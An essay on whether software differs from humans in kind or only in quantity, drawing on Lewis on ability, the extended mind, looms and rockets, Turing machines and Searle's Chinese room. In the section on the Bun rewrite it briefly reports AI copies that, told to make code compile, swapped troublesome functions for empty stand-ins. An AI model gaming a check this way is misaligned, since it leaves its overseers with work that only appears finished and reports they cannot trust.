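# Can software do anything in principle that humans cannot, or are technological differences always differences of quantity?

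## What the question asks

Whether software can do anything that humans could not do even in principle depends on people as much as on machines. The question belongs to the philosophy of mind and the theory of computing, and it has come up again because several large companies now say they are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems at least as capable as people.

Most people immediately give one of two answers to this question, and both are true because they take "cannot" in different senses. Some say that a pocket calculator already does things they cannot, meaning things they can't do now, in their heads, before they lose patience. Others say that a calculator, like any program, only does what they could do themselves more slowly, given paper and as many years as the work took.

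Much of the disagreement comes from the words "in principle". They mean that something is possible once limits of time, patience and materials are set aside, and people who disagree about machines have often set aside different limits without saying so. A clerk with an unlimited lifespan could work out by hand whatever a payroll program works out, but he could not do it by Friday's payday for a firm with forty thousand employees.

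### Two kinds of difference

The payroll program differs from the clerk in quantity because it does the same thing faster, and could also do it for longer, more cheaply or more often. Two performers differ in kind when one does something the other could not do with any amount of time, effort or help from other people. One person cannot carry a piano upstairs but four can, so a machine that carries pianos differs from a person in quantity.

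This is a stricter use of "kind" than the everyday one. By this definition, email differs from postal mail only in quantity, though someone might well say it changed the nature of correspondence, since a letter from Europe to Australia once spent months at sea. A difference in quantity can still be very large, and it can still do harm.

### What "can" leaves open

Both definitions depend on the word "can", which is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes two senses using the example of a tennis player. When she stands at the line with ball and racquet, she has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she still has the general ability, because she has trained for years and served many times. The clerk has the general ability to work out wages, but on Thursday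 evening he lacks the specific ability to work out forty thousand of them by morning.

The best-known example comes from Lewis (1976), *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, which asks whether a time traveller could go back and kill his grandfather before his father's conception. It seems that he can, since he has a good rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice, but it also seems that he can't, since the grandfather died in bed decades later. Lewis accepted both answers and explained why with a comparison. An ape can't speak Finnish because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's own did not, so in that sense he could. But he added "don't take me along to Helsinki as your interpreter", because he had never had the training.

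On this account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context has to settle which ones. The more facts are included, the less a person or machine can do. Lewis let speakers include few facts or many, and objected only to people who switch between the two and then claim to have found a contradiction. The two quick answers about the calculator depend on holding different facts fixed. The person who says that it beats her holds fixed the speed and memory of her own head, while the person who says she could do the same sums more slowly holds fixed little more than knowing how to add and carry.

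Lewis's account has problems as a complete theory of ability. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, points out that speaking Finnish is compatible with Trump's being President. Lewis's account therefore implies that, relative to that fact, a person who has never studied Finnish can speak it, which is absurd. Garrett takes "compatible" to mean logically compatible, which he guesses is what Lewis meant. Adding the laws of nature would weaken some of his other counterexamples, but not this one. He also reports an objection from the philosopher James Van Cleve that if every "can" is relative to some list of facts, nobody could say outright whether a man facing a crocodile can escape.

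Lewis's warning survives these objections, even if his theory needs repair. The man with the crocodile is obviously interested in one particular list, which is everything true of him and the crocodile at that moment. The interests of people who ask about machines are less obvious, so they need to say what they are holding fixed. An employer choosing between a clerk and a program wants to know what each can do by Friday, while a philosopher may want to know about the limits of the human mind.

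The phrase "any amount of time" also leaves a loophole, because a person with unlimited time could succeed by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime but doesn't have the ability to do it. With unlimited throws he would hit it again and again, still without the ability. Similarly, someone who made random noises for long enough would at some point utter a faultless Finnish sentence. If lucky successes counted, unlimited time would give everybody nearly every ability, and the question would no longer be interesting. So the extra time has to go into work that the person controls. Trying every combination of a bicycle lock in order is controlled work, however dull, because the lock opens when the number is right and the person can tell.

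### Which human?

Anyone who compares a machine with "a human" also has to say what the human may use. People usually have one of three baselines in mind.

If the comparison is with an unaided person, meaning one human being with no tools, then software can trivially do things that humans cannot. For example, nobody could multiply two numbers of a million digits each without writing anything down, even with unlimited time, because the working does not fit in human memory. But this has little to do with software, since a sheet of paper also holds more than a person can remember, without raising deep questions about human limits.

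At the other end is equipped humanity, meaning all people together with all the tools they have made. The answer is then trivially no, because software is one of those tools and equipped humanity does whatever a program does by running it. No program could be a counterexample, so we learn nothing about programs from this answer.

The middle baseline is a person with paper, meaning one human being with writing materials, written instructions and as much time as needed. Answering the question for this baseline requires an argument. The usual argument is that a universal machine, a computing machine that can carry out any program given enough time and memory, can do nothing that a person with paper cannot also do.

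AI researchers have also run into the problem with equipped humanity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes artificial superintelligence as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest. "Superhuman" requires a human standard, and that standard rises as people get better technology and textbooks. Taken to the extreme, no system could meet the definition, because humans could match it on any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task.

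Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the tools that humans may use in the comparison. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster. Even twenty thousand experts would put in two hundred thousand working years, about as much as a whole research field or a large corporation could. The experts keep their computers and libraries, but Genewein and colleagues judge that the resources of 2010 would not be enough for them to build a superintelligence first.

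They considered and dropped another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. That standard could be much harder to meet, because people working with a very capable AI might still improve on what it does alone. The definition could also lead readers to think, wrongly, that people would have no role left, when someone would still have to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile.

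The 2010 standard is a sensible way to keep the comparison meaningful, but it measures only results, not how a system gets them. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A system could therefore pass by being, in effect, a much larger and faster version of the group of experts, so passing would not by itself show a difference in kind rather than quantity.

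Some philosophers argue that tools can be part of the person, which would make the unaided person a rather artificial figure. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Inga, who wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. It should make no difference whether the information is inside or outside the skull if it is used in the same way. Not every tool qualifies, however. Otto always has the notebook with him, consults it routinely, uses it easily and trusts what it contains. Clark and Chalmers think that the internet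 would fail several of these conditions for most people. A calculator could meet them, and Gertler, summarising their argument, gives the example of one that its owner always keeps clipped on and regularly uses. If that calculator is part of its owner's mind, then she is comparing herself with a part of herself when she says that it beats her. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the same outlook to people who work with AI, on the ground that building "hybrid thinking systems" is basic to human nature.

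Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply with a joke. Why did the pencil think that two and two make four? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Their point is that a close connection between two things doesn't make one a part of the other. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle act on it constantly but aren't part of it. To show that a notebook belongs to a mind, one would need to explain what makes a process mental, and then show that the notebook takes part in such a process. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, a defence of the extended mind, reports that they consider this logically possible but think it doesn't happen in the actual world.

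The objection is good against the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but weaker against the more modest claim that people should be allowed their notebooks when we compare them with software. Clark and Chalmers mention long multiplication with pen and paper as an ordinary case in which things outside the brain do some of its work. The person multiplying gets the product right whether the paper is part of her or only an aid. That is reason enough to take a person with paper seriously as a baseline, without settling the philosophers' disagreement about the boundaries of the mind.

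### Four tests

"Could a human do it?" still combines several questions. Four tests address them separately and are used to judge the cases that follow, from the railway to superintelligence.

1. Could a human carry out the steps? Hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers at a glance. But a schoolchild can multiply two digits, write one figure down and carry the other, and long multiplication consists of little else.

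2. Could humans do so in the time available? In the computer game Tetris, players turn falling shapes so that they fit into gaps. Clark and Chalmers cite figures from the researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio: turning a shape by ninety degrees in the mind takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes about three tenths of a second. If the shape lands in half a second, the player who relies on imagination gets the right answer too late.

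3. Could a human learn the skill? Lewis could not speak Finnish, but nothing in his anatomy stood in the way of lessons. Learning a skill is more than carrying out steps. A tourist who reads a sentence aloud from a phrase book has followed the instructions and still can't speak the language.

4. Does the task depend on what the performer is made of? Lessons would not have helped the ape, whose larynx and nervous system are the wrong ones for speaking Finnish.

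The tests can give different answers for the same task. The slow Tetris player fails only the second, so by the strict definition the button has an advantage in quantity, even though the player still loses the game. The ape would fail even after a thousand years of lessons and alongside a thousand other apes, which is what a difference in kind requires. Some tasks are harder to classify because a person could copy out every step on paper without ever acquiring the skill. In these cases, the machine's advantage is one of quantity over a person with paper, but one of kind over an unaided person.

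## Looms, locomotives and rockets: what earlier machines added

People on both sides of the argument about software appeal to older machines. Those who think programs only save labour can point to the power loom, which made cloth much as hand weavers had, only faster. The rocket supports the view that machines can do new things, because people could not reach the Moon without one. Both examples are sound, so we need to know how the loom differs from the rocket and which of them software resembles.

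### Spinning and weaving

*Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, an extract from 1835, describes how a spinner using the old one-thread wheel turned it with one hand and drew out the cotton with the other while the spindle twisted the cotton. Thousands of cottagers worked like this all day and still could not supply the weavers.

Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) estimate in *After the great inventions* that a hand spinner of the 1760s made about eight hanks of yarn a day, each 840 yards long. A worker on an early spinning jenny, a hand-driven frame with sixteen spindles, made about twenty-six. By the early 1830s, each worker on the mule, a much larger machine that ran partly on steam or water power, made about 828 a day. A man working two mules with a few children to help him spun nearly as much in one very long day as a hand spinner had in a year.

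The jenny had sixteen spindles but only tripled output, because each was much slower than the hand wheel. Its builders could not easily reproduce how fingers draw and twist cotton, so threads kept breaking and the spinner had to stop and mend them. Most of the increase came over the next fifty years, as mechanics made the machines bigger and faster and mills needed fewer people to run them.

Marx explained in *Capital Volume One* that the spindles mattered because a worker's hands and feet limit how many tools he can use at once. German manufacturers once tried to make one spinner work two wheels with both hands and both feet, but this was too hard. A later treadle wheel had two spindles, but Marx joked that spinners who could manage both were about as rare as people with two heads. The jenny had twelve to eighteen spindles from the start, and the human body did not limit how many more a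 builder could add.

Marx also calculated that turning 366 pounds of cotton into yarn took 150 hours of work with mules and would have taken 27,000 hours by hand, 180 times as long. But this ratio is just the number of spindles per worker in his example, because he assumed that a hand spinner produced no more yarn on her one spindle than a mule did on each of its spindles. Maw and colleagues criticise later historians for similar reasoning. Their own estimate of the labour saved in the 1830s, about a hundredfold, is safer, though they admit that their sources are fragmentary.

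In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) calculates that an American weaver in 1902 made over twenty-five times as much cloth in an hour as one in 1802. The weaver in 1802 had one handloom, while the weaver in 1902 had seven or eight power looms. Power looms still needed a lot of attention because yarn broke and shuttles flew out, and a beginner might keep a loom running for only a fifth of the time. In a later version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, Bessen (2012) attributes much of the growth in output to better workers, who spent less time watching each loom.

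Even the engine mattered less than one might expect. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2021) report that one worker with hand tools could turn and fit one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers using specialised machines and dividing the job could finish 125 to 150, or forty to fifty times as many per person. But in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack (2022) uses a nineteenth-century American survey of hand and machine labour and finds that steam and water power account for only about a third of the average difference in production times, and perhaps less.

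All of these are differences in quantity. Marx was right that a spinner has only two hands, but a hundred spinners at a hundred wheels could match the mule worker of 1830. Maw and colleagues note that nobody in Britain produced the very fine yarn known as 80s, which runs to eighty hanks a pound, before the invention of the mule. Indian hand spinners were already making such yarn, at a rate that one historian puts at about forty-two working days a pound. British spinners lacked the skill to make it by hand, and the mule let them produce it without learning that skill.

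### The hammer and the lathe

Marx thought other machines went further. The steam hammer uses an ordinary hammer head, but one so heavy that "not Thor himself could wield it". One such hammer weighed over six tons and fell seven feet onto a thirty-six-ton anvil. It could crush a block of granite to powder or drive a nail into soft wood with light taps.

His second example was the slide rest, which he credited to the engineer Henry Maudslay. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, which the worker had to hold and guide by hand. The slide rest clamps the tool and moves it along a straight track, so it replaces the hand rather than any particular tool. Machine-makers needed exact planes, cylinders and spheres, and Marx quotes a contemporary who wrote that no amount of experience could enable even the most skilled worker to make them as easily, accurately and quickly by hand.

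He concluded from such cases that a workshop without machines could never have produced the hydraulic press or the modern power loom. He treated all its workers together as one "collective labourer", and held that even this collective was limited in strength, eyesight and steadiness. If he was right, these machines did more than speed up the workshop, because hiring another thousand craftsmen would not have helped.

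### From walking to orbit

Travel offers examples of both sorts. In the 1840s and 1850s, emigrants to California travelled about two thousand miles from the Missouri River in four to six months, and most of them walked beside their wagons. In 1869, when the railway across the American West had just opened, the Union Pacific company advertised a journey from Omaha, on the same river, to San Francisco in less than four days. The train was at least thirty times as fast, safer and far more comfortable, but people could already reach California on foot.

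Walking works over any distance because a walker can stop for the night and continue from the same place the next day, adding to the miles already covered.

Flight is different, because a person who flaps her arms gets almost no lift, and flapping for a year or alongside a thousand other people doesn't bring her any closer to flying. Human muscle can power sustained, controlled flight in the right aircraft, although until 1977 it was reasonable to say it was too weak. That August the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the *Gossamer Condor*, designed by Paul MacCready's team, around a figure-of-eight course in California and won a prize that had been on offer since 1959. In June 1979 he pedalled its successor, the *Gossamer Albatross*, across the English Channel in two hours and forty-nine minutes.

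Allen's legs were no stronger than those of athletes a century earlier. But the *Albatross* had a wing almost thirty metres across and, because it was made with carbon fibre and thin plastic film, weighed only about thirty-two kilograms without him. It could stay up on roughly the power that a trained cyclist can sustain for a few hours. Humans therefore cannot fly with their arms alone, but they can fly without an engine if they have a good enough wing.

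No wing will get anyone into space, where there is no air to hold it up. Suppose that someone throws a stone upwards so hard that it never comes back. The stone needs enough energy of motion at the start to pay for the whole climb. Gravity weakens with distance, and the total cost of the climb comes to the same as lifting the stone through one Earth radius, *R*, at the full surface strength of gravity, *g*. Setting the two energies equal gives ½*v*² = *gR* for each kilogram, so

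*v* = √(2*gR*) = √(2 × 9.81 m/s² × 6,371,000 m) ≈ 11.2 km/s.

This is the escape velocity, and it is the same for a pebble and a ship. A low orbit needs less, about √(*gR*), or 7.9 kilometres a second, because an orbiting object keeps falling around the Earth and never has to leave it.

A good jumper leaves the ground at about three metres a second and rises half a metre. She loses all that speed on landing and starts the next jump from rest, so a million jumps take her no higher than one. A thousand people jumping together go no higher either, because each still leaves the ground at three metres a second. A rocket can go higher because it keeps pushing after it leaves the ground, so each second of thrust adds to the speed it already has.

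### Tasks that add up and tasks that do not

Cumulative tasks, such as moving a heap of earth or crossing a continent, can be finished by adding up many small efforts. Threshold tasks fail entirely below a certain force, speed or precision. The difference is whether the result of one effort is still there when the next begins. Miles travelled, spun yarn and finished musket stocks remain, but a jumper loses her speed when she lands, so she can't add one jump to the next to get higher.

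Machines differ from people in quantity at cumulative tasks. At threshold tasks they can differ in kind, but not always, because people can sometimes reach a threshold by combining their efforts, as four people do when they carry a piano. People pulling on the same rope add their forces together, but a thousand people walking together still move at walking pace. Combining muscle power is also difficult in flight, because a second pilot adds weight as well as power.

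People can also turn one sort of task into the other with the right equipment. Nobody can swing a six-ton hammer, but someone with ropes and pulleys can raise six tons a little at a time, using a catch to hold the weight while she rests, and then drop it to deliver the same blow as the steam hammer. One blow from seven feet takes about 127,000 joules, which is about half an hour's work for a labourer at a steady seventy-five watts, even if the pulleys waste nothing. Marx reports that many of the great hammers struck seventy times a minute. She could crush granite at her slower rate, but she could hardly forge iron, because red-hot iron doesn't stay soft for half an hour.

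Patient people could build up accuracy gradually by hand, even though it looks like a firmer threshold because adding more workers does not make anyone's hands steadier. To make extremely flat metal surfaces, craftsmen took three plates, rubbed them against one another in pairs and scraped away the high spots wherever two of them touched. Two plates can fit together perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if all of them are flat. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, publicised the method in 1840. Workshops used surfaces of this sort to make better machines.

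This weakens what Marx wrote about the collective labourer. No craftsman guiding a tool freehand could match the slide rest, and a workshop that relied on freehand work would never have made a good hydraulic press. But people with hand tools made the first slide rests, and then used them to make more accurate ones. Its methods limited the collective labourer at least as much as its muscles and eyes did.

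Even the journey into space could become a matter of accumulated effort. Lifting a seventy-kilogram person clear of the Earth's gravity takes about 4.4 billion joules of work, which the same labourer could do in five or six years of eight-hour days, but she has nothing to climb. Engineers have long discussed a cable rising from the equator to beyond about 36,000 kilometres, the height at which satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. A climber could go up as slowly as she liked, and if she let go at that height she would already be in orbit. Nobody has a material strong and light enough to build such a cable, so for now people can reach orbit only by rocket.

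So whether a task is a threshold task depends on the equipment people have. Software will be judged against a person with paper, but paper doesn't help anyone lift or fly, so here it makes more sense to compare machines with any number of people using hand tools. By that standard, the mule, the locomotive and even a single blow of the steam hammer differ from people in quantity. The rocket differs in kind, because no number of people with hand tools but no engines can put anything into orbit. But people built the rocket, so it doesn't surpass what humans can do with all their equipment.

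### Does software resemble the loom or the rocket?

The largest recent example of a program doing skilled intellectual labour closely resembles a spinning mill. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript code, and its makers wrote most of it in a language called Zig. It suffered from memory errors that another language, Rust, would have caught before the program ran. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator describes moving all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in eleven days. He was the only engineer, supervising up to sixty-four copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

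The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* stresses Sumner's preparation, which began with about three hours of discussion to settle how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. He then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth corrected them. When the copies had translated all the code, none of it worked. They then had to clear about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and pass a test suite with more than a million checks.

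They also made some odd mistakes. Early on, several copies ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compiled. He mostly dealt with such problems by changing the instructions and running the process again. Marx had described the factory worker's new job as watching the machine and correcting its mistakes, and Sumner's work over the eleven days was similar.

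Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If each of them worked 230 days, one engineer with Claude did roughly sixty times as much per day, a gain in the same range as that for the musket stocks. The estimate deserves some caution, because nobody ran the comparison and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The new version introduced nineteen known faults, since fixed, most of which came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. There is some outside evidence that the new version works. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) found it inside a widely used Anthropic product and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

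Human programmers could have done every part of the job. Sumner had begun Bun by translating someone else's program line by line from one language to another, without AI, and he wrote the first version in a year. The port was also a cumulative task, because each translated file stayed translated while someone worked on the next. The new program was useless until nearly the end, but so is a bridge that reaches three quarters of the way across a river, and its builders have only a quarter left to build.

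The saving still made a practical difference. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, because they could not have improved Bun or fixed its faults in the meantime. Without Claude, they would have gone on repairing the old version. A difference in quantity can easily decide whether people do something at all, just as cheap yarn let people wear cotton clothes who could never have afforded hand-spun ones.

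Genewein and colleagues expect this to happen to intellectual work in general. They call this "cognitive industrialization" and cite the Bun port as an example of what AI can already do at considerable expense. They estimate that better chips and more efficient programs cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work by at least three-quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Buyers could switch between suppliers of such work as they do with any standard product. This could happen even if AI systems never learned to do anything new.

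The forecast depends on trends that may not last. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced systems might need much more computing, and that people might need those systems for a large share of useful work. In computer security, for instance, cheaper AI helps attackers as well as defenders, so both sides may use more of it. Tasks that still require people would delay the rest. The comparison with industrialisation is still a good one within its limits, but it likens software to the spinning mill. It concerns the price of work that machines can already do, so it does not support the idea that software is like a rocket.

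Software also differs from all of these machines because it supplies no force of its own. A locomotive burns fuel to pull harder than any person can, and a rocket reaches a speed that no jumper can. A program is a list of steps, such as comparing two symbols, copying one of them or adding two digits, and a person could do any of these with a pencil. A person can also match a program's precision, since ten more decimal places in a sum only require more lines of working, whereas a craftsman's hand shakes however long he practises. Software comes closest to the rocket's threshold when an answer is worthless after a deadline, because a person working by hand may be too slow to meet it.

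The rocket does not show that software can do something new in kind. A crowd with hand tools cannot match a rocket because it cannot produce the thrust, and no step in a program needs thrust. Nor does the loom show that software differs from people only in quantity. Hand weavers understood the cloth they were making, whereas someone who worked through Claude's steps by hand would be adding and multiplying numbers, and might produce a page of Rust without being able to read it.

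## Carrying out a program with pencil and paper

Working through Claude's steps by hand would take an enormous amount of arithmetic, but an ordinary person could do each sum. The strongest argument that software differs from people only in quantity starts from this fact. The argument goes back to the English mathematician Alan Turing, who worked out what following a set of instructions involves in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

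### When computers were people

In the 1930s, the word "computer" meant a person. Many thousands of computers worked in business, government and research. Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* describes a computer of this kind as a clerk who follows a rote procedure. Turing's 1936 paper, the first in *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004), analyses what these clerks do. Turing wanted to prove that no fixed method could decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. To prove this about every possible method, he first had to define "method" exactly.

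Turing imagined a clerk calculating on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book, and left out whatever the calculation could do without. The paper can be one long strip, because no calculation needs a second dimension. The clerk must use a finite number of different symbols, since otherwise some would be too alike to tell apart. She can take in only a few squares at once. Turing's example was two long rows of nines, one a digit longer than the other, which we can't tell apart at a glance and have to compare figure by figure. She also has a finite number of "states of mind" that matter to the work, such as remembering that she has a one to carry. What she does next depends only on her state of mind and the symbols in front of her. At each step she changes at most one symbol or shifts her attention a short way along the strip, and she may also change her state of mind.

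A Turing machine does the same with a tape in place of the strip of paper. It scans one square at a time, and a table of instructions fixes what it does. One of Turing's own examples has four states and starts in state *a* on an empty tape:

| State | Square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | blank | print 0, move right | *b* |
| *b* | blank | move right | *c* |
| *c* | blank | print 1, move right | *d* |
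| *d* | blank | move right | *a* |

The machine repeats four steps forever, and a child could carry them out with a pencil: print 0, skip a square, print 1, skip a square.

"State of mind" may sound too vague for mathematics, so Turing gave a second version of the analysis that doesn't use the term. A clerk can always stop, forget the job and return to it later, as long as she leaves herself a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a clerk who does only one step at each sitting and then writes the next note. Everything she needs to continue the calculation is then on paper rather than in her head.

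Turing admitted that all arguments for his definition of calculation ultimately appeal to intuition. But the American logician Alonzo Church had reached a very different definition slightly earlier, and Kurt Gödel had given another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, logicians soon showed that all three cover exactly the same calculations. The claim that a Turing machine can carry out every rote procedure became known as the Church–Turing thesis.

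### One machine for every program

A table of instructions is a row of symbols, so someone can write it on a tape. Turing described a machine that follows a table written on its tape. The machine looks up the line that fits the current state and symbol, makes the change given there, records the new state and looks up the next line. It does a different job when the tape holds a different table. This is the universal machine, and an ordinary computer is one too, except that its memory is limited.

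A clerk can also look up a line of a program and follow it, so she doesn't need a new skill for each new program. In a 1948 report, Turing called a person working from written rules a "paper machine", and wrote that someone with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". Two years later he explained digital computers to philosophers as machines meant to do whatever a human computer could do. The machine's memory takes the place of the human computer's paper and book of rules. By his figures, a hundred sheets of paper with fifty lines of thirty digits each would hold about as much as three of the computers then working at Manchester.

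Turing's 1936 analysis was meant to show that a machine can do whatever a clerk can do by rote. The argument about software depends only on the converse, that a clerk can do whatever a program does. This is easy to show, because Turing based his machine's steps on the clerk's. The argument would hold even if someone discovered a kind of rote procedure that no Turing machine could carry out.

### The argument in steps

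1. A program is a finite list of instructions, and a digital computer carries it out in steps as simple as reading a symbol, writing one or going to another line.
2. A person with paper can carry out each of these steps.
3. If she can carry out each step, she can carry out the whole series, given enough time, paper and care.
4. The result depends on the instructions and the data. It doesn't depend on who or what carries out the steps.
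5. So a person with paper can produce every result that a program produces.
6. So software differs from a person with paper only in quantity.

If we say on these grounds that a person could "in principle" run any program, we ignore the limits of her lifespan, patience, paper and accuracy. We don't assume she has a better mind, since she only ever has to understand the next instruction.

Many programs use chance, and Turing allowed for this by including instructions to throw a die, which a clerk can also follow. To carry out a program that responds to cameras or messages, the clerk must be given the same data. But the argument covers only results that can be written down. Turing thought that a digital computer could replace any machine in a very wide class, but he excluded machines such as bulldozers, steam engines and telescopes. Similarly, a clerk could work out what a rocket's guidance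 program would do at each moment, but would need a rocket to put the results into effect.

### A hash, a word and a game of chess

In *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper*, Shirriff (2014) did by hand part of a calculation that normally runs on specialised chips. The digital currency Bitcoin depends on this calculation, called SHA-256, which turns a block of data into a string of 256 ones and zeros, called a hash. Bitcoin miners compete to find a block whose hash starts with a long run of zeros, and since nobody knows a short cut, they have to try one block after another.

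SHA-256 repeats a round of operations 64 times, and a patient twelve-year-old could learn to do all of them. Each round starts with eight numbers, *A* to *H*, each written as 32 ones and zeros. In one operation, the person compares *A*, *B* and *C* place by place and writes down whichever digit at least two of them share, so that 0110, 1100 and 0101 give 0100. In another, she copies the digit from *F* wherever *E* has a one, and from *G* wherever *E* has a zero. She also makes copies of *A* with the digits shifted round by fixed numbers of places, writes a one wherever an odd number of the copies have a one, and does the same for *E*. Then she adds up several of the results.

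One round took Shirriff 16 minutes and 45 seconds. A miner's hash normally takes 128 rounds, because Bitcoin applies SHA-256 twice and the miner can reuse some of the earlier work. At his speed, a hash would take 1.49 days without a break, or 0.67 hashes a day. The mining machines of the time were about a quintillion (a billion billion) times as fast, but they were doing the same calculation. Shirriff also worked through the final round for a block that miners had already found, and he got the same zeros they had.

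A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, involves far more steps, though they are even more familiar. It produces text one word-fragment at a time. To get the next fragment, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called parameters and adds up the products. It repeats this through dozens of layers until every fragment in the vocabulary has a score, and then picks one with a high score, usually with an element of chance. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per fragment. For a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, this gives

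2 × 7,000,000,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

Even at ten seconds per operation, which is optimistic for a multiplication, the clerk would need 1.4 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 4,400 years without sleep, to produce one fragment, such as "the". At five digits each, the parameters alone would fill about 23 million sheets of the size that Turing described.

People have also run a program by hand and got a useful result. In 1948, Turing and the economist David Champernowne drew up rules for choosing a move in chess. The rules gave ten points for capturing a pawn, thirty for a knight or bishop, fifty for a rook and a hundred for a queen, plus a point for each extra square a piece could reach and three for castling. The player had to follow captures and checks several moves ahead. Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against the rules and lost. He later remembered that the arithmetic was "extremely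 tedious with pencil and paper" and that they had probably made a number of slips. Turing started to code the rules for the Manchester computer but never finished.

### Short lives and careless clerks

Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. Nobody lives for 4,400 years, and a person who works two thousand hours a year for forty years would need nearly five hundred careers to produce one fragment. No actual person can run a language model by hand, and it may seem like cheating to say that she could if she were immortal.

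Turing's notes are a better answer to the clerk's mortality than imagining her immortal. If she can leave a note that lets her continue the next morning knowing nothing except what it contains, then someone else could continue from it instead. Five hundred people could work on the fragment in turn, and the last could finish it without having met the first. A line of clerks with endless successors and endless paper is a universal machine. One mortal clerk with a finite stack of paper is not, and neither is any real computer, since it will also wear out and run out of memory. Turing estimated in 1948 that no real machine could do a job of more than about 10²⁰ steps, assuming that light has to travel at least a centimetre between steps and that nobody will wait longer than a century. Both the person and the machine are universal only if we imagine them with unlimited time and memory, and it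 would be unfair to do this for the machine alone.

Mistakes are a bigger problem than the death of the person calculating, because a successor inherits them. A reader who checked Shirriff's working commented that he had added a 5 instead of a 6. In a hash, one wrong digit early on spoils everything after it. Even Turing's published description of the universal machine contained what Donald Davies, who joined his group in 1947, called "quite bad programming errors". When Davies pointed them out, Turing was annoyed and said they didn't matter, because the thing was right in principle.

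He was entitled to say so, because a person can make fewer errors by taking more time. If a clerk makes one slip in ten thousand steps, she would make about 1.4 million slips over the language model's fourteen billion steps, and the result would be worthless. But if seven clerks do every step separately and use the majority answer each time, at least four must slip on the same step to cause an error. The chance of this is about 35 × (1/10,000)⁴ for each step, and only about one in twenty thousand over the whole calculation. This assumes that they slip independently and compare their answers carefully. One clerk could also do each step seven times. Her unreliability therefore makes the work seven times as long, which is a difference in quantity.

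### Following the steps without having the skill

The step from 5 to 6 is harder to defend. Someone who produces the same results as a program may still lack the ability that the program seems to have, just as a tourist can read from a phrase book without knowing the language.

The American philosopher John Searle built his best-known argument on this possibility. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself, with no knowledge of Chinese, alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He has rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another, and for choosing which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside regard the symbols they pass in as questions about a story and the symbols he returns as answers. With good enough rules, his answers could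 be as good as a native speaker's, but he would still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding, in a machine or a person.

Thirty years earlier, Turing had answered a related objection, that a machine doesn't really write a sonnet unless it does so because of thoughts and feelings. He pointed to the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. If a machine could defend its choice of words under questioning as well as a good student, he thought most people would accept that it was thinking. Searle designed his room to pass this sort of examination, so that good answers would no longer be enough to show understanding.

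The most common response is the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the charge that Searle asks about the wrong party. On this view, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the sheets of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. A single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

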